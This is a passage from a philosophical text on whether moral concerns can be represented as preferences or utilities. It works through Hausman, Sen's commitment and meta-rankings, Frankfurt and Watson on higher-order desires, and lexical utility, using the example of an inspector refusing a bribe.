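If a preference is whatever guides choice, then "Ana refused because she preferred to refuse" seems true but uninformative, because we could have said the same whatever she had done. Hausman agrees that such explanations are trivial, and uses the point against revealed preference theory. He argues that if people had preferences only among the things they choose between, the answer to why someone chose x would always be that they preferred x.

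He says his own theory avoids this because it derives preferences among actions from preferences among their consequences and beliefs about how likely those consequences are. In his example, an economist can explain a vote by the voter's preference about who wins, although no single voter chooses the winner. Past votes between two candidates help predict a vote between two new ones only if those past votes are evidence of what the voter thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities.

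Ana's colleague, who refuses because she fears prosecution, shows how much this can add. Expected utility theory weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose the colleague assigns 0 to refusing, 1 to signing and getting away with it, and −9 to signing and facing prosecution. If she thinks the probability of prosecution is p, the expected utility of signing is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

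This is below 0, the utility of refusing, whenever p is more than one in ten. If she believes the chance is one in five, she refuses. If she then hears that the inspector has retired and lowers her estimate to one in fifty, she signs. The news makes no difference to Ana, who would sign only if someone replaced the brakes. Explaining the two women's choices by their beliefs is not trivial, and it distinguishes two people who rank signing and refusing the same way.

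It works less well when a moral motive is about the act itself. Imagine the building is due for demolition and nobody will use the lift again, but a bank wants the certificate for its files. Ana still refuses, because signing would be a lie. Her preference against lying can't be traced to any further consequence. The theorist can count "having lied" as part of the outcome, but then the explanation is that Ana wouldn't lie because she prefers not to have lied, which is hardly better than the one we started with. Hausman himself calls the theory a very poor tool for understanding how people deliberate, and thinks economists should say more about how preferences form.

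### Angner, Thoma and Hausman's reply

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Erik Angner argues against treating preferences as total comparative evaluations. He starts from Hausman's claim that nobody could rank a huge number of alternatives consistently without somehow settling the conflicts between competing considerations. Angner takes this to commit economists to a theory of how preferences form, in which people work out a total judgement from many partial ones. He objects that economists' models contain no such process, that cognitive science provides evidence against it, and that the founders of post-war economics refused to explain where preferences come from.

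In his 2024 reply, Hausman concedes that some of his wording invited this reading, but says he never meant it. Nobody achieves a complete and transitive ranking of everything, he argues, so economists have no such process to model. Calling preferences "evaluations" means only, he says, that they are rankings that influence choices. He doesn't accept the authority of the post-war economists, and thinks that Samuelson and others misdescribed their own practice.

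This answers most of Angner's objections, but it leaves "evaluation" meaning very little. A preference can now be an evaluation even if the person has never judged that one thing is better than another. That makes it easier to say that both of Ana's choices express preferences, but saying so tells us less about either choice.

Johanna Thoma disagrees with Hausman about whether preferences are in the mind at all. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourists, who treat preferences and beliefs as only ways of redescribing what people do, from mentalists, who treat them as real phenomena that, like electrons, we can't observe directly. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, as Hausman does. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) argues that economists can keep an essentially behavioural notion of preference if they accept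 a limited mentalism about which options people are choosing between.

The limited mentalism is meant to deal with choices made under false beliefs, like Romeo's. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony eats there only because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. Thoma would say that Tony was choosing from a list without Vesuvio on it, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers Bella Napoli to Vesuvio. Hausman objects that we can then no longer tell what either man chose by watching him, since both went to the same restaurant. He also argues that a hypothetical choice, which is a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available, is already a mental preference.

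Thoma's second argument starts from the fact that people ordinarily have preferences between coarse options such as coffee and tea. Context independence requires far finer options, such as coffee on a morning with an important meeting. She infers that the preferences in decision theory can't be the mental states we talk about in everyday life. Hausman answers that choices are no finer than mental states, and that in practice a theorist refines the options only as far as the problem requires. Guala observes that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too, and Hausman concedes that his account covers only human preferences and is less general than one based on choice.

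In *The specter of revealed preference theory*, Beck (2024) examines and rejects three strategies for rehabilitating the behavioural view. Hausman seems to have the stronger argument, at least about false beliefs. But who is right matters less to the dispute about morality than one might expect. A behaviourist can distinguish Ana from her colleague by what each would do if there were no risk of prosecution, and a mentalist can also ask what each believes and cares about. Neither theorist needs to decide whether those concerns are worthwhile.

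### How much of the objection remains

The critics' first claim was that moral concerns don't outweigh others merely by being stronger. Defenders can agree, because a ranking doesn't record strength. Ana can rank refusing above signing no matter what the client offers, just as the woman in the cinema puts rows before columns. Defenders can also accept that losing her scruples would turn Ana into someone she now rejects. People have preferences about what sort of person to be, and Ana's can include keeping her scruples.

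Calling everything that guides choice a preference only partly accounts for the claim that moral concerns answer to reasons. Ana's ranking takes the worn brakes into account, but the client also has a total comparative evaluation, and he finds the brakes irrelevant. Anyone who thinks he ought to consider them needs a standard that neither ranking supplies.

The defence is weakest at explaining the demands that morality makes on other people. Ana prefers that the client not want false certificates, and the client prefers that Ana not mind signing them. Calling both of these preferences tells us that each wants the other to be different, but it doesn't explain why only Ana has grounds for complaint.

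## Sen on commitment and on ranking one's own rankings

Hausman wants one ranking that takes in everything Ana finds relevant. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks economists expect too many different things of one ranking. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) starts from a remark by the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth did not believe this about the people around him, most of whom he took to be impure egoists. But he thought it was close enough to the truth in war and trade, and the assumption let him answer precisely the old question of whether selfish people who bargain with one another end up serving the general good.

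According to Sen, later economists protected the assumption by making it true by definition. If preferences are whatever choices reveal, Ana maximises her utility when she refuses to sign, and anyone who takes "utility" to mean her own good will conclude that she was looking after herself. A raving altruist also counts as a maximiser, as long as his choices are consistent. Sen calls this *definitional egoism*. He compares it to an exam question he once faced in Calcutta, which asked candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then say which they would choose.

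### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. His example, which the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes, is torture. If knowing that people are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*.

Sen thinks that acting on sympathy is in one sense egoistic, because other people's pain hurts you and you feel better when it stops. Commitment breaks the link between what a person chooses and how well off she expects to be. In the simplest case, she chooses an option she believes will leave her worse off than another would. Sen also allows for commitment when she expects to benefit from her choice. Suppose Ana refuses a bribe and expects her refusal to win her a prize worth more. She still acts on a commitment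 if she would have refused without the prize.

Sen's story of two apples shows how much the distinction can matter. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. This would be a good argument if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, enjoying his friend's pleasure in the large one. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, and that he expected the same from his friend.

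We can test Ana in a similar way. Suppose she could sign, take the 5,000 euros and then swallow a pill that made her forget the lift. The pill would remove her reason to refuse if she refuses only because worrying about the residents would make her miserable, but not if she refuses because signing would put them in danger. Most of us have both kinds of reason, and Ana probably does too.

Commitments need not be impartial or noble. In the closing pages of *Rational Fools*, Sen warns against assuming that people who aren't egoists must be serving humanity as a whole. Many commitments are to a class or a community. A gang member who goes to prison rather than name his friends has a commitment in Sen's sense, and so does a clerk who works hard at a dull job when nobody is watching.

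Sen also argues that a society without commitment would work badly. He imagines two people who each act sensibly by the standard of self-interest. A stranger asks a local man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check it for valuables.

How often people act on commitments is an empirical question, and Sen expects the answer to vary from one area of life to another. He thinks economists can't settle it just by observing choices, and would also need to ask people about their reasons and consult their own. This makes the claim harder to test, but the example of the apples shows why he is right. The first boy would have taken the small apple on either motive, and we can tell which one he had only because he complained.

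### One ranking with four jobs

More broadly, Sen complains that economists give each person a single preference ordering and then use it to describe her interests, her welfare, her opinion about what should be done, and what she actually chooses. These can all differ, and Sen writes that someone who had no use for the distinctions would be "a bit of a fool". On the evening when Ana signs the certificate just to get the client off the phone, signing is in her financial interest. Her welfare may be better served by refusing, since she will lie awake thinking about the residents. She thinks she ought to refuse, but she signs. No single ordering of the two options can match all four facts.

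Hausman can accept this complaint because he wants to use his ranking for only the last of the four jobs. It is a stronger objection to an economist who infers from Ana's refusal that refusing made her better off. Still, a theorist who uses the ranking as Hausman does will need something else to describe what Ana thinks she ought to do.

### Commitments that change a person's goals and commitments that displace them

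In a later paper, *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated three assumptions that economists often make together:

- A person's welfare depends only on what happens to her.
- Her only goal is to increase her own welfare.
- In each choice, she pursues only her own goals.

Sympathy conflicts with the first assumption. If the residents' safety makes Ana happier, her welfare depends partly on theirs, though her only goal may still be to increase her own. Some commitments conflict with the second assumption. If Ana wants the residents to be safe whether or not this makes her happier, she has a goal besides her own welfare. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such commitments *goal-modifying* in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005).

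Sen also rejects the third assumption. He thinks people sometimes act on a rule, or on somebody else's goals, without making those goals their own. Pettit calls these commitments *goal-displacing*. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes a man in a window seat on a plane, enjoying the sun. The passenger beside him asks him to lower the shade so he can see his screen to play a computer game. The man thinks the game is silly and his neighbour would do better to read the news. He lowers the shade anyway, because he doesn't think the window seat gives him the right to decide how other people spend the flight.

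Pettit accepts goal-modifying commitments but thinks that goal-displacing ones make no sense. If the man lowers the shade intentionally, he must be trying to bring something about and must believe that lowering the shade will help. Whatever he is trying to bring about is one of his goals. It may not be his neighbour's enjoyment of the game, but then it is something else, such as being considerate. If moving his hand served none of his goals, he would be moving it as a sleepwalker might, and it would be odd to praise his good manners. An apparent case of displacement is therefore either a change of goals or not an intentional action.

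This argument is hard to resist if a person's "own goals" include whatever she is trying to do. Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality Versus Practical Reason*, points out that the phrase is ambiguous. The goals Ana acts on are trivially hers, since she is the one acting on them, but it is a further, substantive claim that they are about her. Pettit's argument relies only on the trivial claim, so it gives no support to egoism. But Sen needs a sense of "own goals" that is neither trivial nor egoistic. It might cover what a person would like to happen, apart from any rule she accepts or request she has received. In that sense the man in the window seat does seem to act against his goals. He would rather have the shade up and his neighbour reading the news, and he might be pleased if the computer's battery ran out.

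In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen replied that a person can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. Living among other people gives her reasons to take their goals into account. On this view, good manners limit how the man pursues his goals rather than giving him a new one. Pettit could answer that the man also aims to keep within that limit. He does, but we learn that he has this aim only by asking what the rule requires of him. The description "he had the goal of complying" fits anyone who follows any rule, so we learn little about this rule from it.

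Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) introduces another answer, which Schmid developed. He grants Pettit that intentional action needs a goal, but denies that the goal must belong to one person. When Lena plays the cello part of a Schubert quartet, the goal is that the four of them play it well. She couldn't achieve this alone, and without the other three her part would make little sense. Schmid thinks that such a goal belongs to the players together and is not a sum of four private ones. This seems to describe the quartet well, but it describes the man on the plane less well, because he shares no project with his neighbour beyond getting to the same airport.

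Elizabeth Anderson's *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), a comment on Sen, gives the most developed account of acting with others. In the game described earlier, Ana and a stranger each decide whether to keep 10 euros or pass them on to be doubled. If Ana asks "What should I do?" and cares only about her own money, the answer is to keep it. Anderson suggests that people who see themselves as members of a group ask "What should *we* do?" and look for a principle on which every member could act. "Keep your own money while the other passes hers" is not such a principle, because the two players can't both follow it. The remaining plans are that both keep or both pass, and each player gets more if both pass, so they should pass.

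Anderson concludes that the rational principle of choice for Ana depends on who she takes herself to be. Maximising the satisfaction of her own preferences is rational only if she regards herself as an isolated individual. Pauer-Studer describes this view as a moderate Kantian extension of Sen's position, because it asks people to act on principles they could share but doesn't derive the whole of morality from the concept of a rational being.

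An obvious worry is which group counts. Suppose the client tells Ana that they are in this together and will both do better if she signs. He is asking "What should we do?" and has found a plan that both of them can follow. To reject it, Ana has to say that the residents belong in the group too. This is surely right, but it is a moral judgement that she can't derive from the word "we".

If Pettit is right, a theorist can treat any commitment as one more goal, but if Sen is right, a list of a person's goals leaves out some of what moves her. Either way, she still has a preference ranking. The man on the plane lowered the shade when he could have left it up, so he preferred to lower it, in the broad sense of "preference", whoever's goal he was serving.

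### Harsanyi's ethical preferences and Sen's meta-rankings

A theorist could represent moral judgement separately by giving each person a second ranking, as the economist John Harsanyi did in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). A person's *subjective preferences* are those she actually has, whether they rest on her own interests or on anything else. Her *ethical preferences* are those she would have if she impartially considered only what is good for people. Harsanyi thought that people might take this impartial attitude only in rare moments.

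To find Ana's ethical preferences, we ask what she would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Suppose that besides Ana there are 20 residents, and that we can compare how much each person gains or loses. Ana gains 5 units if she signs, and each resident loses 2, because of the danger. If she refuses, nobody gains or loses anything. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 21 people would expect signing to bring her

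(5 − 20 × 2) / 21 = −35/21, or about −1.7 units.

Refusing would bring her zero. Ana's ethical preference is therefore to refuse, even if her subjective preference is to sign. (The client has a stake too, but he would have to gain more than 35 units to change the result.)

Sen welcomed the second ranking but objected that Harsanyi doesn't explain which ranking a person should act on when they conflict, and that he leaves no place for a commitment to some people rather than to all. Ana might lose by going on strike with the other inspectors in her city, and an impartial observer might think the strike did more harm than good. If she went on strike anyway, her reason would be her commitment to the other inspectors rather than her own welfare or everyone's.

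Sen's alternative is the *meta-ranking*, a ranking of rankings. Let X be the set of actions open to a person, and let Y be the set of all possible rankings of those actions. A meta-ranking orders the members of Y, for example by how morally good it would be to have each ranking or to act on it. Suppose Ana can sign, refuse and say nothing more, or refuse and report the client to the authorities, which would lose her much of her business. Sen labels some possible rankings with letters, and in Ana's case they might look like this.

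| Ranking | What it describes | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | The most moral ranking, in her view | Report | Refuse | Sign |
| C | What she would actually choose | Refuse | Report | Sign |
| A | Her welfare, including sympathy | Refuse | Sign | Report |
| B | Her interests, ignoring sympathy | Sign | Refuse | Report |

Her moral meta-ranking puts M first, then C, then A, then B. Ana refuses the bribe, but she thinks it would be better to be a person who reported it, and her choice ranking leaves that judgment out. If she can't bring herself to report it, she would still rather act on C than on A, because someone who acted on A would sign if reporting were the only alternative.

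A ranking of rankings can be much more detailed than a single ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, leaving out ties, and those six rankings can be ordered in 720 ways. With four options there are 24 rankings and about 6 × 10²³ ways to order them. Nobody has opinions that detailed, but Sen's definition doesn't require Ana to order every ranking in Y. She might only be sure that M is better than B.

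Rankings of rankings can also describe some ordinary wishes. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" would choose lamb tonight, but would rather have a ranking with the vegetarian dish on top. A smoker can wish he enjoyed smoking less. These wishes don't have to be moral, and Sen thought people could also order rankings by an ideology or by class interests.

### Two prisoners who act on rankings they do not have

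Sen's most surprising use of the idea is in the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess and implicate the other. Pacuit's *Rationality (Lecture 14)* gives numbers for this dilemma and for a similar situation called an assurance game. The table below shows how one prisoner might rank the four outcomes, with 4 for the best. The last column adds a third ranking, which Sen discussed in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), with one possible set of numbers.

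| What he does / what the other does | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent / silent | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Silent / confesses | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Confesses / silent | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Confesses / confesses | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If both prisoners really have the ranking in the first column of numbers, confessing is better for each whatever the other does, as keeping the 10 euros was. Both therefore confess, and each gets 2.

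Now suppose that the prisoners still have this ranking but act as if they had the assurance ranking. A prisoner with the assurance ranking wants to stay silent if the other stays silent and to confess if the other confesses. If each is confident that the other will stay silent, both will. Both then do better by their actual ranking, getting 3 instead of 2.

How confident must they be? If we treat the gaps between the numbers as meaningful, as in expected utility theory, and q is the probability that the other stays silent, then a prisoner acting on the assurance ranking compares

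staying silent: 4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

confessing: 3q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + q

and stays silent if q is more than one half. If both act on the other-regarding ranking, they need no confidence at all, since that ranking favours silence whatever the other does. The result is again 3 each. Sen suggested that a moral meta-ranking could put the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the prisoner's dilemma ranking last.

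None of this proves that a selfish prisoner has a reason to stay silent. If the other prisoner acts as if he were other-regarding, the selfish prisoner gets 4 by confessing and only 3 by staying silent too. If he stays silent while the other confesses, he gets 1, the worst result. The two do better if both pretend to be other-regarding than if neither does, but each does best if only the other pretends. They would have to be persuaded some other way, for example by asking, as Anderson does, what they should do together.

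The example works better as an argument about evidence. An economist who watched both prisoners keep silent could record that each prefers mutual silence to every other outcome. If "prefers" means "would choose", this may be correct. But the economist would be wrong to conclude that mutual silence serves each prisoner best, because each would serve a shorter sentence by confessing while the other kept silent. Sen's prisoners have one ranking that describes their interests and another that describes their choices, so no single list of numbers can represent both.

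### Frankfurt on wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a related idea six years before *Rational Fools*, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished *first-order desires*, such as wanting a drug, from *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to desire. He was mainly interested in *second-order volitions*, in which someone wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act.

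Frankfurt illustrates it with addicts. One hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to resist, and he wants to act on the second desire, so when he takes the drug he feels that a force other than his own will made him do it. Another addict has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton* and doubts that he is a person in the full sense, although he may be very clever about getting the drug. A third addict is glad to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what the craving is like. She wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, so she has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

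The three addicts take the same drug, so an economist who knew only their choices might give them the same ranking. Frankfurt and Sen can both tell them apart. At the higher level, Frankfurt's addict sides with one of two desires, while Sen's agent orders whole rankings, including those that come second or third. This lets Sen describe a compromise, such as Ana's preference for C over A when she can't manage M.

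Frankfurt was also clear that a second-order volition need not express a moral view. Lena may want her desire to practise to prevail over her desire to stay in bed without thinking that lying in bed is wrong. Taylor built his account of strong evaluation on Frankfurt's distinction, and added that the person must judge her desires by their worth. Without some such addition, appealing to second-order attitudes distinguishes people who care what moves them from people who don't, but it doesn't distinguish moral concerns from others.

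### If a meta-ranking guides choice, is it just the final preference?

Defenders of a single ranking can put a dilemma to Sen. If the meta-ranking affects what Ana does, it does so by leading her to act on one of the rankings in Y, and that ranking is then her total comparative evaluation. If it doesn't affect what she does, an economist who wants to predict her choices can ignore it.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* contains a good example of the first possibility. A man orders the vegetarian dish because he prefers a world in which he orders it, not because he prefers the dish itself. The post treats this as a principle overriding a preference. A defender of the broad sense would say that the man liked the lamb better but, all things considered, preferred the vegetarian dish. Both accounts describe the same events at the table. The defender is right that the man has a final ranking and that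 it puts the vegetarian dish first.

The dilemma is less convincing about the second possibility. In the table above, Ana acts on C although she ranks M higher, so her meta-ranking doesn't determine how she answers the client. It may still affect other choices. Another inspector, Boris, also refuses bribes and never reports them, but he thinks reporting clients is officious, and his meta-ranking puts C first. When the city proposes a law that would oblige inspectors to report bribes, Ana votes for it and Boris votes against it. Ana may feel ashamed when she reads about an inspector who did report a client, and Boris may feel irritated. We couldn't have predicted these differences from how each of them ranks signing, refusing and reporting alone.

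The defender can widen the list of options to include the law. Ana ranks "a law that obliges me to report" above "no law", and Boris does the opposite. More generally, a theorist can pair each ranking Ana might have with each action she might take, and put all the pairs, such as "wants lamb, eats vegetables" and "wants vegetables, eats vegetables", in one order. This single ordering can contain everything that was in the meta-ranking. So Sen has not shown that a person's judgements about her own preferences require more than one ordering.

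But the large ordering contains them only because its entries now mention preferences. We still have to distinguish what Ana wants from what she wants to want, and the theorist has moved this distinction from the rankings into the options. Ana also can't choose most of the pairs. She can decide to report the client, but she can't simply decide to be someone who finds it easy. A theorist who defines preference by its role in determining choice therefore has little use for many of these pairs, though they matter a great deal to Ana.

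### What gives the higher desire its authority

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson raised a different problem for Frankfurt by pointing out that a second-order volition is itself a desire. If an addict's craving conflicts with his wish to resist, a wish that the wish to resist should win adds a third desire to the conflict. Watson asks why it should have any special standing. A person might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins.

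Ana could easily have such a conflict. She wants the 5,000 euros and doesn't want this desire to move her. Suppose that, after years of watching other inspectors get rich, she also wants to care less about which desires move her. If the higher desire always has authority over the lower, she should now follow her wish to care less, at least until she forms a wish about that wish. It would be strange if she could make bribery acceptable by forming another, higher desire.

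Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can identify *decisively* with one of her desires, and that no further question then arises at higher levels. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared her to someone checking a sum, who may stop when she is confident that she would keep getting the same result. This explains how someone can end the regress without being arbitrary. But the person doing the sum is checking whether her answer is correct, and that depends on the numbers, not on her willingness to stop.

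Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn gives a better reason to distrust meta-rankings. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, which he has always been taught is stealing. He wishes he were the sort of boy who would turn Jim in, but he can't do it because he likes Jim. He decides he must be wicked and will go to hell. Huck's moral meta-ranking puts the ranking he acts on near the bottom. Most readers think he did the right thing and was mistaken about his own desires being wicked.

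Watson instead distinguished what a person *values* from what she merely wants. Valuing begins with a judgement about what is worth doing, and only afterwards leads her to approve or disapprove of her desires. This fits Ana's case much better. She saw the state of the brakes, decided that nobody should certify the lift, and only then thought less of her wish to be paid for certifying it.

Pauer-Studer reaches a similar conclusion about rationality in general. She discusses Sen's example of a man who sets about cutting off his toes. If he replaces a blunt knife with a sharper one, he has improved his means, but nobody would say that he is now behaving sensibly. She argues that we need some standard for judging ends. Second-order desires could restrict them, as could etiquette, prudence or morality. But if the man also wants to want to cut off his toes, we will hardly think better of the plan.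 Sen holds that rationality includes scrutinizing one's aims, and to do that the man has to consider what his toes are good for, as well as what he thinks of his own desires.

This affects Sen less than Frankfurt, because Sen offered meta-rankings as a way to express moral judgements and did not claim that a ranking becomes moral by being about other rankings. Ana's meta-ranking puts M first because she thinks people in her position ought to report bribes. Her client, who admires people who don't let scruples cost them money, could order the same four rankings with B first, and his ordering would also be a meta-ranking by Sen's definition.

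## Whether a utility scale can express a difference in kind

Ordinal utility ranks options without measuring how far apart they are. In the two numberings of Ana's day, for example, the size of the drop between refusing and signing meant nothing. Critics often complain that the language of preference makes refusing to do wrong differ "only in degree" from liking strawberry, but this complaint doesn't apply if the language is that of ordinal utility.

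The complaint depends on a scale where the size of the gap between two options is meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, with the tools for building one. Their method infers the scale from the gambles a person would accept.

### Measuring a scruple with gambles

Suppose the kiosk below Ana's office sells only vanilla, and the nearest strawberry is across town. If she goes there, she will have to rush the afternoon's paperwork, and there is a probability p that she will sign a false certificate. If she stays, she will have time to check everything. (To keep the sums short, let the risk of staying be zero, and ignore for now the difference between signing by mistake and signing knowingly.)

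We can give vanilla the number 0 and strawberry the number 1. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but after that Ana's attitude to risk fixes the rest. If the false certificate gets −1,000,000, the expected utility of crossing town is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1,000,000) = 1 − 1,000,001p

This is above 0, the utility of vanilla, whenever p is below 1 in 1,000,001. At any smaller risk, Ana goes for the strawberry.

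In practice we would work backwards from the risk p at which she is indifferent between going and staying, which gives the certificate a utility of −(1 − p)/p. A more scrupulous engineer, indifferent only at a risk of one in a billion, would give it −999,999,999. Choosing a different zero and unit would not change the ratios between the gaps in utility. The critics' phrase is literally true here, because on every scale that fits Ana's gambles, the drop from vanilla to the false certificate is a million times the drop from strawberry to vanilla.

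Even so, the million describes the risks Ana would take, which may not match how much worse she thinks the certificate is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that an outcome we have twice as much reason to choose does not necessarily have twice the utility, because it may be right to be cautious about risk.

### Continuity

Ana's number exists only because the theory assumes *continuity*. If someone ranks x above y and y above z, continuity requires that for some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, they rank a gamble that gives z with probability p and x otherwise above getting y for sure. It also requires another such probability at which they rank the gamble below y. If x is strawberry ice cream, y is vanilla and z is signing the false certificate, then Ana must be willing to run some risk of signing it to get strawberry instead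 of vanilla.

Most people live by the axiom, though it sounds outrageous when put like that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we may drive a friend to the airport even though we might hit and kill a pedestrian. If Ana drives across town for strawberry ice cream, she risks killing someone, and hardly anyone would blame her.

Continuity implies a price for a wrong only when the chance of it is small enough, but the client wants to pay Ana for a false certificate that she is certain to have signed. Many economic models also imply a price for a wrong that is certain. In *Kantian Ethics and Economics*, White explains that preferences in such models involve trade-offs, so someone who buys less soda when its price rises should also give less to charity when a tax deduction shrinks. But a utility function does not guarantee that everything has a price.

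Suppose Ana would not sign for any sum, but otherwise prefers more money to less. Let v be 1 if she refuses and 0 if she signs, and let m be the euros she receives. Then

u = v + m/(1 + m)

is a utility function for her ranking. The fraction grows with m but never reaches 1. Refusing and getting nothing has a utility of 1, signing for 5,000 euros has about 0.9998, and signing for five million has about 0.9999998. The client can raise his offer for ever without reaching 1. So when experimenters find "sacred" values that people won't trade for money, or people in surveys refuse to name a price, they have not shown that those people lack utility functions.

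### Debreu's counterexample

Ana's ranking in this example is *lexical*. She compares any two options first by whether she signs, and by the money only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if their first letters match. The woman in the cinema treated rows and columns this way. A single number can represent Ana's ranking because the first comparison involves only two possibilities, signing and not signing.

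Now suppose that the first comparison is about how safe the residents are, that safety can be any real number, and that Ana counts her scoops of ice cream only when safety is exactly equal. In symbols, she ranks (s, i) above (s′, i′) if s is greater than s′, or if s equals s′ and i is greater than i′. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents a ranking like this on the whole plane of pairs. His proof fits into the first footnote of his paper, according to *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*, a set of answers to textbook exercises. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, sets out the steps:

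1. Suppose there is such a function u. At any level of safety s, Ana ranks two scoops above one, so u(s, 2) is greater than u(s, 1). Between these two numbers is an interval that belongs to s.
2. If s′ is safer than s, she ranks even one scoop at s′ above two scoops at s, so u(s′, 1) is greater than u(s, 2). The interval for s′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for s.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Since the intervals do not overlap, we can pick a different fraction for each level of safety.
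4. Mathematicians can put all the fractions in one numbered list, but no such list can contain all the real numbers. There are therefore not enough fractions to give each level of safety its own, and the function u cannot exist.

Someone with this ranking is never indifferent between two different pairs. Soda can compensate an ordinary consumer for losing some juice, but no number of scoops can compensate Ana for any loss of safety.

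This theorem is a limited threat to utility functions, because the obstacle arises only when the alternatives can't be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. If they can be listed, Dean can take them one at a time and give each a number that fits among those already assigned, since there is always another real number between any two. Ana's instruments show a limited number of decimal places, so the levels of safety she can tell apart could be listed. A single utility function could then put safety lexically above ice cream. She faces a more serious difficulty when she doesn't know what her actions will bring about.

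### Utilities with more than one entry

In the 1950s the mathematician Melvin Hausner asked what is left of expected utility theory without continuity. In his answer, as summarised in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), the utility of an outcome becomes a *vector*, a list of numbers, and we compare the lists lexically. Fishburn gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, proved a version for people who can't rank every pair of options.

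Ana's three outcomes need two entries each.

| Outcome | Moral entry | Enjoyment entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, no false certificate | 0 | 1 |
| Vanilla, no false certificate | 0 | 0 |
| False certificate | −1 | 0 |

To evaluate a gamble, we calculate the expected value of each entry separately. Crossing town for strawberry comes to (−p, 1 − p), and staying for vanilla comes to (0, 0). Since −p is below 0 for every p above 0, Ana stays, no matter how small the risk or how much ice cream the café across town is giving away.

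This ranking violates continuity, but Stefánsson (2024) notes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that lexical utilities satisfy all the other axioms of expected utility theory. They also allow degrees within each entry, so two false certificates can be twice as bad as one. A theorist who wants wrongdoing to differ from disappointment in kind, not just in amount, can therefore express this mathematically by giving up one axiom.

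Non-moral concerns can also have lexical priority, so having it is not what makes a concern moral. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) collects examples from many parts of philosophy. On the usual reading, John Stuart Mill thought intellectual pleasures better than any quantity of merely sensory ones, and Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser music could make up for the loss of Mozart's. Huemer adds that such views apply as much to what a person has reason to pursue for herself as to what she should do for others.

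### The price of giving up continuity

With two-entry utilities, Ana would avoid much more than trips for ice cream. Any certificate she signs could be false, even after a careful inspection, and each further inspection would make this slightly less likely. Since even the tiniest reduction in that risk outranks every ordinary good, she should keep inspecting through dinner and the night, unless she can do better by never signing anything. Her enjoyment matters only if two options carry exactly the same risk, which would hardly ever happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this approach implausibly fanatical.

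*Absolutist* moral theories forbid acts of some kind whatever the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the general problem of what an absolutist should say about an act that has only a probability p of being of the forbidden kind.

Huemer considers forbidding the act whenever p is above zero. He thinks an absolute duty to keep promises would then make every action wrong, because anything Ana does might break a promise she has forgotten. Parfit's view of art would similarly require every charitable donation to go to the arts before it goes to people whose lives are barely worth living, because almost anybody has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if we pay for the training.

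An absolutist could instead forbid the act only when p is exactly one. But Ana can't be certain that the lift is unsafe. The client could always tell her that the brakes might hold, so the prohibition would never apply to anything she does.

### Thresholds

This leaves a threshold somewhere between zero and one. No benefit can justify the act above that threshold, but a large enough benefit can justify it below. Any exact figure is arbitrary, since nobody can say why the limit should be 0.1 per cent rather than 0.2, but that seems tolerable because speed limits are arbitrary too. It is harder to explain what happens when someone runs more than one risk.

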